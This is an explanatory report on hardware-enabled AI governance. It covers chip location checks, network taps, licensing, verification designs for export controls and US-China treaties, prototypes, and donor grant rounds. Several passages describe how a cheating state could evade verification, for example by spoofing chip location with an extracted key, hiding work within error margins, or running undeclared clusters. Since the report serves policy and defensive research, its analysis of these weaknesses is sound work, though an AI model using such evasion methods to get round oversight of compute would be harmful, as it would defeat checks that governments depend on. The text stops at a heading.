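# Research groups, funders and prototypes behind hardware-enabled AI governance

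## What hardware-enabled AI governance is, and the stages from design to tested system

Hardware-enabled AI governance is the use of computer chips, servers and attached devices to check, or sometimes limit, what people do with artificial intelligence. It relies on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs), which are features of AI hardware, or of software tied to it, that help verify or restrict how the hardware is used. One HEM provides evidence of which country a chip is in. Another is a device on a data centre's cables that stores a fingerprint of the traffic.

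Work on hardware-enabled AI governance has two purposes. The first is to help enforce US export controls on advanced AI chips. Smugglers get around these controls, and American officials would like to know where the chips end up. The second, more distant purpose is an agreement on AI between rival states, in which each could check the other's compliance without seeing its models, code or customer data. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) presents export enforcement as a chance to try out mechanisms that a broader agreement would need later. Such an agreement is still hypothetical, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes the international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation.

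### Why check the chips

Building a large AI system takes data, algorithms and computing power (compute). Data and algorithms are information that anyone can copy onto a drive without leaving much of a trace. Compute is harder to hide, and Ansari gives three reasons to build rules around it. It is detectable, because a big training run needs buildings and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a government can stop a buyer from getting chips. And it is quantifiable, because one can count the arithmetic operations that went into a model.

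The chips also come from very few places. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. A handful of governments could therefore count new chips at the source, or require a new feature in all of them.

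Some laws already base obligations on the amount of compute used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on the makers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. But developers report their own compute figures, and Ansari found no independent technical means of checking them in the EU, the United States or the United Kingdom.

HEMs work mainly on chips that someone has already found, and a mechanism on a known chip gives no information about chips in an undeclared warehouse. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, say a verifier must confirm both that declared uses follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite counts by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips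 to an owning company but located the buildings for only 15 per cent of the total. (Epoch was looking only for large sites, so a determined search would do better.) Satellites reliably find facilities that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden capacity is the part of verification that would fail first if dangerous systems came to need fewer chips.

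### What a verifier may want to know

Before anyone can check an agreement, someone has to turn its goals into specific claims. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats this step as a separate task. For chips, the claims are mostly about where the chips are, how many are working together, what type of work they are doing, and which model is involved.

Location is the simplest property to verify. A server in a known place sends a message to the chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within one millisecond is at most 150 kilometres away. The operator can delay the reply, which makes the chip look more distant, but cannot speed it up. The method's weak point is that an attacker who extracts the chip's secret key could have another machine answer in its place.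 *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, judged this method, backed by physical inspections, the most robust and feasible way to locate chips. It also warned that the method's shortcomings had received too little attention, and predicted that the method would give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, which may be enough for export enforcement.

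The number of chips working together matters because training a large model requires thousands of them to exchange data very fast. The 2025 *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* from Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, describes one approach that lets a chip communicate at high speed only with a predefined set of others. This would not affect ordinary users but would make it hard to build a giant cluster from chips sold for small ones.

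Software can also learn to recognise the type of work a computer is doing. Training, which produces a model, differs in power draw and network traffic from inference, which runs a finished model to serve users. Ansari reports classifiers that distinguished AI training from other computing with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, but the operators were cooperating. No one has systematically tested the classifiers on an operator who disguises the work, which is the case that matters for a treaty.

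The most demanding claims concern the model itself. One example, from *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, is the claim that the model on a set of chips is a particular one that has passed agreed evaluations. Researchers disagree about how much detail a verifier needs. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that totals such as the number of operations used in training are too coarse, and that the evidence should identify every individual run of a model. Cankaya considers an approved model doing forbidden work the hardest violation to catch. Longview Philanthropy was open to flexible systems of that kind but noted that narrow mechanisms, each built to verify one property, might be easier and more desirable.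 A narrow mechanism gives a spy less to steal, but it becomes useless if the negotiators settle on a different rule.

### Provers, verifiers and covert adversaries

Suppose the United States and China agree that no company will deploy a new model until it has passed a joint set of safety tests. When China checks an American data centre, the American side is the prover, the party that operates the hardware and makes claims about its use, and the Chinese side is the verifier, the party that checks those claims. The roles swap in a Chinese data centre. The verifier fears that the prover is secretly running an untested model, and the prover fears that the verifier will use its equipment to steal the prover's technology. Cankaya designs for the worst case, in which each party is a government colluding with all its domestic companies.

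Perfect security against such opponents looks hopeless, but the idea can still work because a state in an agreement usually wants to stay in it, or at least to look as if it does. The cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell call a party that is willing to cheat only if it expects not to get caught a covert adversary. Such a party is deterred when the probability of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, exceeds the expected gain from cheating.

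Random sampling can make that probability large even when the verifier checks few jobs. If a verifier checks one job in every thousand, chosen at random, and the prover runs 3,000 forbidden jobs, the chance that all of them escape detection is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 per cent. This holds only if every job leaves a record and the check recognises forbidden jobs. Much of the engineering in this field is meant to ensure those two conditions.

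The model has weaknesses. A mismatch in the records might come from cheating or from a faulty memory chip, and a cheater who can plausibly blame the equipment has less reason to fear detection, so Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on how to investigate anomalies. A state can also build a copy of the verification system at home and practise on it unobserved. Some adversaries don't mind getting caught. Longview Philanthropy believes that HEMs are unnecessary for companies that don't want to cheat and probably cannot stop a state that tampers openly, which leaves covert adversaries as the ones worth designing for. Ansari takes a similar position from an engineering perspective, arguing that hardware should make tampering evident, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards do, but need not make it impossible.

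### In the chip, around it, and on the cables

A mechanism can be built into the chip, where much of the necessary technology already exists. In remote attestation, a device signs a statement about its identity and the software it runs, which someone elsewhere can check. The device signs with a secret key, so no one without the key can forge the statement. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the machine's owner and operating system, and confidential computing means running work inside such environments. Aarne (2025) explains how these fit together in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*. A chip first proves that it is, say, a genuine NVIDIA product with current security updates, then sets up a TEE, and can then attest to the code inside. This could let an outsider learn a model's general architecture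 without receiving its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

Researchers disagree about how far such hardware can be trusted. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, pointed out that AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA already sell chips with many of the necessary features, though commercial versions are generally not designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. It estimated that leading firms could close the gap in 18 months to four years. Cankaya thinks the field should largely stop trying to build chips that two rival states would both trust. Researchers have shown that a saboteur can plant a flaw by changing the chemical doping of the silicon, which adds no circuits and leaves almost nothing for an electron microscope to find. Some of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different verifiers in mind. CNAS was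 thinking primarily of American export controls, where the verifier can rely on American chipmakers in a way that China could not if it were checking an American data centre.

Engineers can build a secure enclosure around the chip, which is a casing that resists, detects or records physical tampering. It could enclose a single chip, a circuit board, a tray or a whole rack, and it must let heat escape and give technicians access. A fine electrical mesh in the walls can detect a breach and trigger erasure of the keys inside. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024*, by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, proposes the most ambitious version, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), which adds an auditable processor that checks the chip's activity against updateable rules.

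Outside the chip, a network tap can copy or fingerprint the traffic on a data link, and analog sensors can measure power use. Baker and colleagues note that these devices could be added to chips already in service. Alone, they produce only a record of traffic or a power curve, and someone must still check whether it matches what the prover declared.

One way to check declared work is recomputation, which means rerunning a sample of it to see whether it gives the declared output. In Cankaya's design, the tap turns all traffic into hashes, short codes that change if the data change but do not reveal the data. The verifier receives only the hashes. Later the verifier picks some at random, and the prover must feed the matching data into an isolated room inside its own data centre. Computers belonging to each side rerun the job there and compare results, and only the verdict leaves the building.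 If the data are missing or don't match the hash, the prover has failed. If the rerun gives a different output, either the declaration was false or the equipment was at fault, and an investigation follows.

Hardware would be only one of several verification methods. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists it beside software audit trails and protections for whistleblowers, and Baker and colleagues add interviews and national intelligence. They consider the human methods closest to ready, and expect that cheaters could evade the hardware methods until research advances substantially. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more hopeful about timing, and says that verification in data centres could be possible within a few years, given serious effort, using narrow-purpose devices and one data centre that both sides have verified.

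### Five stages of maturity

Forecasts like these are hard to compare because a sketch and a working device can look much alike in a policy paper. Ansari makes this complaint and rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from speculative to currently deployable, adapted from engineers' technology readiness levels. The mechanisms a treaty would need most were the least mature. But a readiness scale mainly measures whether a mechanism works, and the operator of the hardware may want the mechanism to fail, so the stages below treat attack as a separate stage.

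| Stage | What exists | Evidence that a project has reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Written design | A specification of the claim, the parts and the expected attacker | A document detailed enough for an outside engineer to criticise or build from |
| Laboratory prototype | A working device or program on a test bench | Measurements on named hardware, with the method |
| Adversarial test | A prototype that a red team, a group engaged to find its weaknesses, has attacked | A report from attackers independent of the builders, giving their access, their methods and what succeeded |
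| Pilot | A complete system on working hardware with real workloads | A host outside the laboratory, a period of live operation, and a record of faults and costs |
| Production | A system in routine use at scale | Operators who depend on it daily, and someone responsible for repairs and updates |

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* is a written design for a gateway device for a cluster's cables, which no one has built yet. It specifies the device's architecture and gives funders a useful estimate of the cost of a demonstration unit, which is about the cost of a small team of engineers for a few months.

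Laboratory tests can reveal practical problems that a design diagram does not show. Amodo's *Memory Wipes* describes experiments on NVIDIA H200 chips with a procedure that clears a machine's memory so that it cannot hold undeclared work. The firm estimated that wiping a newer GB200 system would take about 24 hours, because disks write slowly. Wiping one tray of it would take about 43 minutes, excluding permanent storage. A treaty that required frequent full wipes would therefore leave the operator's hardware idle a lot of the time.

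For the later stages, Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets a fairly strict standard. The startup plans what it calls an attacked pilot, a whole system installed on operating hardware, running live workloads, and exposed to independent attack with public results. A government-funded research institute hosts the equipment and writes the test plan, which Lucid does not see beforehand, and the parties have committed to publishing failures too. The first version covers sixteen H100 chips in two servers, which the company says is neither a frontier cluster nor a treaty-grade system. The plan counts as a design until such a system has run and the attackers have reported.

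Projects need not go through the stages in order. One mechanism can also be at two stages at once, depending on its purpose and the attacker it must resist, so a claim that it is mature means little without specifying both. Confidential computing, for example, is in production for cloud customers who want to keep their data from the cloud company. It still lacks a convincing adversarial test as a way for China to check an American data centre, because the attacker would then be a state that owns the building.

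Several kinds of organisation do this work. Policy institutes such as RAND, CNAS and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy write designs and threat assessments, as do non-profit research groups like MIRI and university centres at Oxford and Georgetown. Small engineering companies such as Amodo and Lucid Computing build and test equipment. Philanthropic advisers such as Longview direct donors' money to the field. Government bodies also take part, and two of the 2024 flexHEG report's authors worked at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Specialists in nuclear arms control bring three decades of mostly discouraging experience with electronics that rivals can both trust. Chipmakers, above all NVIDIA, hold the designs that any built-in mechanism would have to change, and CNAS expected chipmakers to do most of the development.

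## Deciding what to build: the policy institutes and their designs

In October 2023 the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls on AI chips and, in the same document, asked for ideas on hardware features that could limit the training of large and potentially dangerous models. It suggested that it might exempt chips with such features from the controls. The request, quoted in CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), gave policy institutes a reason to specify features instead of describing the idea in general terms.

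CNAS published its design, *Secure, Governable Chips*, on 8 January 2024. Ten days later RAND, a large American research organisation, published its own, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues. CNAS credits the RAND paper with introducing the term "hardware-enabled mechanism". The RAND paper's subtitle lists the two export classification numbers from which Kulp and his colleagues hoped to exempt chips.

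### Licences, fixed sets and a draft export rule

CNAS wanted every high-performance data-centre chip to have a security module, a small dedicated processor. The module checks that the chip's firmware (the low-level software stored on it) is genuine and up to date, and that the chip holds a valid operating licence. If either check fails, the module stops the chip from working. Licences expire, so the owner must keep applying to the manufacturer or a regulator for new ones. The issuer can refuse to renew a smuggled chip's licence, and can make owners install a security patch before they continue using their chips.

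CNAS proposed introducing this in steps. A firmware update could add an early form of licence to exported chips, as an extra precaution for sales to places with a high risk of smuggling. Later chips would show whether someone had tampered with them, which is enough if inspectors can visit occasionally. Eventually, chips would resist tampering well enough to make visits less important. How much of this is necessary depends on how adversarial the buyer is, and CNAS considered minimally, covertly and openly adversarial buyers.

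Offline licensing, one of the two mechanisms in the RAND paper, authorises a chip to perform a set number of operations, after which it slows down or stops. The issuer cannot switch the chip off at will, but can decline to issue the next licence. The count does not show what the operations were for, so the issuer needs other evidence, such as the chip's location, to decide whether to renew the licence.

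Licensing also gives the issuer power over someone else's data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest a milder version for agreements between states. A small, known group of the prover's own chips would approve licence requests, and the verifier would monitor all communication with those chips, so it would know about every licence but couldn't refuse one. The prover would want to keep spare approving chips somewhere very safe, because an attacker who sabotaged the originals could shut down everything else.

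RAND's other mechanism, the fixed set, is the restriction on high-speed links that Longview Philanthropy's request for proposals also describes. CNAS calls it bandwidth bottlenecking and wants the exporter to be able to update the limits as training methods change, without new hardware. The mechanism is useful only while large-scale training depends on such links. *Verification for International AI Governance*, the July 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, deliberately assumes that developers will learn to train large models across scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency. If they do, a buyer could join many small permitted sets over slower connections, and the fixed set would restrict very little.

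The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, went as far as drafting regulatory text. US rules of January 2025 let each firm in a partly restricted country import up to 1,700 H100-class chips a year, worth about $42.5 million, without a licence. Burga points out in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* that a smuggler can set up a shell company for a few thousand dollars and use this allowance. Burga proposes cutting it to 200 chips in the less trusted countries, but keeping the old limit for chips with a new "High Security" certificate.

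To get the certificate, a manufacturer would have to show that its chip either reliably reports that it has not moved to a forbidden place, or becomes much less useful for forbidden work such as training dual-use models. Manufacturers could apply on the basis of location 60 days after the rule appeared, and on the basis of reduced usefulness after ten months. The protection would also have to be costly to defeat, for example because the cost rises with the number of chips an attacker modifies. The scheme could survive an expensive method of unlocking a single chip, but it would fail if the same money unlocked all of them.

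In 2024, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) published a report by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne on location checks for AI chips. CNAS cites an estimate that software-only checks would cost less than $1 million. The Chip Security Act would make companies verify that AI chips stay in authorised places. It was still going through Congress in April 2026, according to WiredGov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

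All these designs need the chipmakers' cooperation, and the institutes have different ideas about how to get it. CNAS proposed to reward companies with promises of future access to export markets, which would cost the Treasury nothing. Burga would tighten the rules on ordinary chips and let companies avoid them by inventing a mechanism and proving that it works. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests a defence contract with NVIDIA, which the government could compel the company to prioritise under the Defense Production Act. Under Burga's approach, a failed mechanism would leave controls no weaker than before. But the approach relies on companies to assess their own products, because the export bureau has too few staff to do it.

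### Designing for a treaty

Ben Harack and 26 co-authors begin the Oxford report with the agreements that states might want, then ask which of them anyone could verify. Besides decentralised training, they make three other pessimistic assumptions: that better algorithms will greatly increase what a given number of chips can do, that armies and intelligence services will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover that work. They intend their proposals to hold up even if all four assumptions come true.

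According to the report, states could already verify agreements to pool resources, because these resemble older international arrangements. No one can yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute. Rules on AI-enabled weapons would remain hard to check even after five years of serious effort, because no army wants inspectors reading the software in its weapons.

*Verification for International AI Governance* presents confidential computing, which some leading chips already have, as promising, and mechanisms that would have to be added to chips as much less so. New mechanisms might require the active help of both NVIDIA and Huawei, and no one can check the entire structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. Even an acceptable design would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips.

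The report therefore offers a second option, in which networking equipment and enclosures record cryptographic commitments to the data passing through them, much like the hashes in MIRI's system design. With either option, the prover later brings the real data to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard together. Programs there check that the data match the commitments and follow the rules, without revealing either side's secrets to the other.

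The authors think that off-chip devices might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and deploy. This is believable for a simple device on the cables between servers. It looks optimistic for a device that must monitor all the traffic between chips, because Baker and colleagues found that this would mean redesigning proprietary hardware, some of which comes in the same package as the chip. The Oxford authors leave open how long the network approach would take at scale and what it would cost.

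### The four claims a verifier must check

Baker and colleagues' report, the most detailed of the institutes' designs, appeared in the same month. Most of its authors, including Kulp, worked at RAND. It covers only work that occupies thousands of high-end AI chips for months. It excludes smaller jobs because a rule that applied to a few dozen AI chips would require inspectors to track gaming computers. About 100 high-end gaming cards have the computing power of 33 H100s.

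Within that scope, the prover confidentially declares its large clusters and what it runs on them. The verifier then has four claims to check:

- The prover really did the declared work. If it says that a certain program and certain data produced a model, they did.
- The declared work obeys the rules. A prover might honestly declare a model and hope that no one notices a missing approval.
- The known data centres did no other large-scale work.
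- The prover has no hidden clusters, whether in a secret building or in an undeclared part of a known one.

If all four claims are true, the prover has complied. The division is also useful for judging someone else's proposal, because a sensible cheater goes for the claim that the verifier checks worst. Suppose a scheme has a 90 per cent chance of exposing secret work in known data centres but only a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden one. The cheater builds a hidden one, and the scheme as a whole is worth about 20 per cent. More money spent on monitoring known data centres would not improve that figure. (Several small violations, each under a different heading, could still add up to a large one, which the authors would handle by setting the thresholds lower.)

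### Six approaches to checking them

The paper describes six approaches, each of which could in principle cover all four claims. Three are technical: security features in the chip, network taps and analog sensors. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence.

The on-chip approach starts from secure boot, a feature that lets a chip run only approved system software. That software could make the chip sign a certificate for every job, recording the code and data it used. No other approach monitors the computation so directly. But the chip has to be both fast and trustworthy, and chipmakers prioritise speed. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this type. Software patches usually cannot fix a flaw in the silicon, so the chips may have to be replaced. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four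 million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre processors shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion.

Network taps avoid this problem because the verifier's equipment is separate from the chips it monitors, and engineers can design it for security alone. The verifier compares a random sample of the traffic with what the declared work should have produced. This requires unencrypted traffic or the decryption key, and either could make the data centre easier to steal from.

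Analog sensors are simpler devices. The verifier looks for jobs that ran slower than expected, chips that drew more power than the declared work needed, or an unexpected pattern in the readings. Confirming that the declared jobs were genuine requires recomputation on trusted machines. Someone could also hide a small share of a large data centre's work within the estimates' margin of error. That small share becomes more dangerous as algorithms improve, so Baker and colleagues think off-chip methods best suit the early years of an agreement.

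The human approaches might work because large projects are hard to keep secret. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4 (not counting Microsoft's), Meta 529 to Llama 3, and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini. Hiding a violation might require many such people to stay silent, along with technicians and suppliers. People can also expose an attack on the technical checks, such as when an employee learns that someone has altered a chip design. A government could respond by using a small, closely watched team, and the paper warns that automated AI research would make small teams more capable.

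Some of the six approaches share weaknesses or rely on one another, although Baker and colleagues call them largely independent and expect each to catch some of what the others miss. Both off-chip approaches need trusted computers to analyse the data, and a flaw in those computers could undermine both. The on-chip approach would counter hidden clusters with chips that block forbidden work, but this works only after someone has found the chip factories and dealt with the older hardware. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that finding the factories would probably take satellites, informants and spies.

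### What the interviews and the problem list add

Baker checked the analysis in 18 interviews with specialists in computer security, hardware, machine learning, AI policy and international relations. The interviewees came from the authors' professional networks, the literature and recommendations by earlier interviewees, so the sample is better for catching mistakes than for measuring opinion.

Some of the answers were discouraging. Six interviewees thought AI chips would be safer with a region reserved for security functions, which NVIDIA's chips lack. One of them also said researchers had broken the protections of every such module they had obtained. Another found it very difficult to persuade hardware companies to give up performance for security, and academics reported that companies rarely ask leading security laboratories to attack their products. Several computer security experts said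 the problem was unlike their usual work. They normally assume that the chip designer, the manufacturer or the cloud company is honest, but here a government might have all three on its side.

This unfamiliar assumption explains why, as of early 2025, most of the specific problems on the authors' list had attracted little or no research. The list has eleven technical items. Several are things to design and make:

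- network taps
- analog sensors
- tamper-proof enclosures for servers
- small computer clusters that both sides can guard
- open designs for a chip's security features, which chipmakers would then have to adopt

Other problems are analytical and remain unsolved. One is whether a program can establish, from the traffic between chips, that a cluster did the declared work and nothing else. Another is whether anyone can show, from a scan of a finished chip, that it matches the published design. A third is estimating how efficiently a job could have run. If a job took 100 hours but a skilled team could have done it in 70, the prover had 30 hours for something else, and the verifier won't notice without a good estimate of the shorter time. The verifier also needs tests for code and data that a cheater has crafted to survive recomputation.

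The paper also covers what to leave off a research programme. According to the paper, counting chip-hours and getting a model to give the same output twice need no significant research, though pilots will probably reveal practical difficulties with the second. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that can show a computation was correct without revealing the data, were far too slow. The paper's rough estimate, based on published figures, is that proving one step of a 13-billion-parameter model's output took about 500,000 times as much computing as producing it.

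For the rest, they recommend development and pilots first, then attacks by world-class experts, then manufacture. Intelligence agencies and the best security teams have little time to spare, and giving them a half-finished prototype would waste it. But with this order, a basic flaw may be found only after a pilot has been paid for, so a developer would do well to get some cheaper criticism before the pilot.

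### Where the institutes differ, and who pays them

| Design | Main purpose | Opponent | What it needs from chipmakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, January 2024 | Export control first, agreements later | Buyers ranging from mostly cooperative to openly hostile | Most of the development work |
| Burga, Institute for Progress | Export control | Smugglers and shell companies in third countries | The mechanism, and proof that it works |
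| *Verification for International AI Governance*, Oxford | Treaty | States with military secrets | Existing confidential computing on one route, much less on the other |
| Baker and colleagues, RAND | Treaty | A government colluding with its own technology companies | A great deal for on-chip checks, little for sensors or interviews |

Several people worked on more than one of the institutes' designs, so agreement between the institutes counts for less than it would if their staff didn't overlap. Aarne co-wrote CNAS's first report, IAPS's report on location, the 2024 flexHEG report and the Oxford report. Burga worked on CNAS's December 2024 paper as an IAPS fellow and then wrote the Institute for Progress's proposal. Miles Brundage is an author of both treaty reports.

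Philanthropy pays for much of this work. The RAND centre behind Baker and colleagues' report is funded by RAND's operating income and by gifts that donors made or advisers recommended. In July 2025 these donors and advisers included Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy, Founders Pledge, Longview and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Fathom and DALHAP Investments supported CNAS's December 2024 paper. DALHAP's money came through RAND, and DALHAP is also on the RAND centre's list. RAND states that donors have no influence on its findings, and CNAS states that it keeps sole editorial control. Still, Longview helps to fund research that calls for more spending on HEMs and also runs a grant programme for them, so a government considering adding its own money should get a second opinion from someone independent of these funders and the groups they support.

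The institutes have some engineering knowledge but not the staff of a hardware company. Tim Fist, an author of both CNAS reports, trained in aerospace engineering and worked at an AI hardware firm. His co-authors on the second report came from behavioural science and from the Senate and State Department. At RAND, Kulp handled the hardware and its secure implementation, and the team used interviews to get expertise it lacked. None of the Oxford authors lists a chipmaker as an affiliation. People with these backgrounds can write a specification and find flaws in one, but all four designs in the table still exist only on paper.

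### Can tools for export control serve a treaty?

A Chinese official would find little to like in the early designs. CNAS treated international agreements as a later application, and Baker and colleagues describe both January 2024 papers as proposals to advance American export-control priorities. CNAS saw an advantage in a few US-allied countries controlling the supply of advanced chips, but that control gives a rival reason to distrust the chips. The licences would let an American company or agency halt foreign data centres. CNAS cites the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency device meant to improve security but built with a back door for officials.

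Burga's proposal rules out selling even certified chips to China or Russia, because a determined state might get around the protections. A treaty between rivals would need protections that hold against those states.

One reply is that some mechanisms serve both purposes. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that location checks could support export controls and also help countries cooperate to keep advanced chips from terrorists and rogue states. This is true but answers little of the objection, because countries that cooperate against a third party are not checking on each other.

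A better reply is that the components are separate from the party that controls them. Secure boot normally accepts only software the manufacturer has approved, but Baker and colleagues think it may be feasible to revoke the manufacturer's keys and let a chosen verifier approve software instead. Enclosures that reveal tampering are useful no matter who inspects them, and so is the experience of having experts attack a device. The 2025 treaty reports also differ greatly from the original agenda. Only one of Baker and colleagues' six approaches depends on features inside the chip, and the Oxford researchers would rather not add new chip features.

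There is also a case for starting with export controls, because governments already enforce them while the treaty is hypothetical, and because Ansari warns that the concentration of chipmaking that makes hardware rules practical will not last indefinitely.

The objection is therefore persuasive against particular mechanisms, especially licences and fixed sets under American control, but much weaker against the field as a whole. Someone choosing projects for a treaty could ask whether each would still work if the verifier distrusted the company that made the chip. A location check that relies on the manufacturer's secret key would not, but a power sensor or a tap on the cables might if both sides can inspect it.

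## Paying for the work: philanthropic grant rounds

Writing a specification costs a policy institute a few salaries, but building the device takes engineers, test equipment and expensive chips, and without a treaty the device has few customers. Private donors have funded some of the early building through two calls for proposals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which helps Jaan Tallinn and sometimes other donors choose grants, ran the first, *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024). Longview Philanthropy ran the second in 2025, for hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs) of all kinds.

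Donors publish figures at different stages, which matters when adding them up. In a call for proposals, donors estimate how much they expect to give. Evaluators then recommend amounts, and a donor may or may not turn each recommendation into a signed award. The recipient spends the award later, sometimes over years. The detailed figures for the 2024 round are recommendations, and the only figure for Longview's call is an estimate.

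### What the flexHEG call asked for

The Survival and Flourishing Fund wanted flexHEGs that would check a chip's work against agreed rules without revealing the work to anyone. A rule might limit the size of a training run, or require every large run to include a standard safety evaluation. The parties to an agreement would update the rules together and broadcast them to the chips. No data would leave a chip without its owner's permission. In theory, this would make chip registries, location tracking and even inspectors unnecessary. Most of the policy institutes claim less for their designs.

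The call's name for the rule-checking program is a "firmware lawyer". An interlock would force every instruction through the program's processor before it reached the main chip. The device would disable itself if it detected tampering, and would have its own power source so that an attacker could not turn off the protection by unplugging it.

The fund expected most components to start at technology readiness levels two to four out of nine, which run from a written concept to a laboratory test. It wanted them to reach level six or seven, where a prototype works in realistic conditions. It hoped for "compelling prototypes" within 12 months.

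Applicants had to define what would count as finishing and give a date for it. They could propose a full system, a single component or a paper design. The fund also invited projects that attacked the design or challenged the assumptions behind it. By default, recipients had to publish their results under open licences. The fund was willing to pay more for faster work and might add a bonus for finishing by an agreed date.

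Companies and individuals could apply only from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, but charities elsewhere were also eligible. Chinese companies therefore could not get funding, although the device is meant to be one that China trusts.

### How the S-Process turns opinions into sums

Four recommenders judged the applications. Matthew Gray and Richard Mallah agreed to be named, and the other two stayed anonymous. According to its announcement of the results, the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a method called the S-Process (short for Simulation Process) instead of a vote. Each recommender enters a marginal utility curve for every application, showing how much good an extra dollar would do given what the applicant has already received. The donors enter similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much money they would entrust to each one's judgement.

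In earlier rounds, a recommender set each curve with three numbers: the value of the first dollar (*v*), the amount beyond which more money would be useless (*m*), and how far the line between those points should bend. If the line is straight, the next dollar to an applicant who already has *x* is worth *v* × (1 − *x*/*m*). A program hands out the money in steps of $1,000. Each donor gives the next $1,000 to the recommender they currently value most, and the recommender passes it to the application where the next dollar is worth most. The program then updates the curves and repeats these steps.

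Suppose a recommender has $400,000 to direct and is considering two applications. The recommender values the first dollar for an enclosure project at 10 points and the first dollar for a chip-analysis project at 6. The value of each further dollar falls steadily, reaching zero at $500,000 for the enclosure project and $300,000 for the chip-analysis project. These figures determine the split, so the recommender doesn't enter a total for either project. The enclosure project gets the first $200,000, at which point its next dollar is also worth 6 points. The remaining $200,000 is divided equally, so the enclosure project ends up with $300,000 and the chip-analysis project with $100,000. One more dollar for either would then be worth 4 points.

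Under this method, applicants can get larger grants by persuading the recommender that they could spend more. If the chip-analysis team had persuaded the recommender that it could use $600,000, with the first dollar still worth 6 points, its grant would have risen to about $133,000.

The S-Process also favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about. A second recommender who thought chip analysis worthless could take away that team's $100,000 only by changing the first recommender's mind. This is probably good in a field where experts disagree about which approach will work, but it means a large grant is not evidence of wide agreement. Recommenders could publicly object to a grant, though none did in this round, and the donors could adjust the amounts at the end.

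### Where the $4.1 million was to go

The call's estimate was that donors would give $1 million to $4 million, and the recommendations came to $4.1 million. About 66 per cent was to come from Tallinn, 24 per cent from the Future of Life Institute (a non-profit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies), and 10 per cent from the entrepreneur Blake Borgeson.

| Recipient | Tallinn | Future of Life Institute | Borgeson | Total |
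|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodo Design | $1,094,000 | $0 | $135,000 | $1,229,000 |
| Earendil, Security Layers Project | $682,000 | $0 | $96,000 | $778,000 |
| Earendil, Standards Infrastructure Project | $547,000 | $0 | $17,000 | $564,000 |
| University of Southern California | $0 | $493,000 | $19,000 | $512,000 |
| TamperSec | $376,000 | $0 | $85,000 | $461,000 |
| Oregon State University | $0 | $254,000 | $17,000 | $271,000 |
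| Worcester Polytechnic Institute (two thirds) and University of Massachusetts Amherst (one third) | $0 | $209,000 | $24,000 | $233,000 |
| Mila | $0 | $23,000 | $6,000 | $29,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $0 | $21,000 | $1,000 | $22,000 |
| **Total** | **$2,699,000** | **$1,000,000** | **$400,000** | **$4,099,000** |

The three engineering companies, Amodo, Earendil and TamperSec, account for $3,032,000, or 74 per cent of the round. Amodo and Earendil alone account for 63 per cent. The four American universities account for $1,016,000, or 25 per cent. Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and the Center for AI Safety share the last 1 per cent.

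All of Tallinn's money was for companies, and all of the Future of Life Institute's was for universities and non-profits. Only Borgeson supported both. The fund doesn't explain this, but the curves are unlikely to have produced such a clean split by chance. The donors may have divided the grantees between them, or the institute, as a charity, may have found it simpler to give to other non-profits.

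The fund warned that some of these grants might not happen if they proved hard to arrange, and that it might add others. It describes the purpose of every grant as general support, though Earendil's is for two named projects. Applicants had to define success in their proposals, but the published list omits those definitions, so outsiders cannot use it to judge whether a recipient succeeded.

### Tallinn's other grants in 2024

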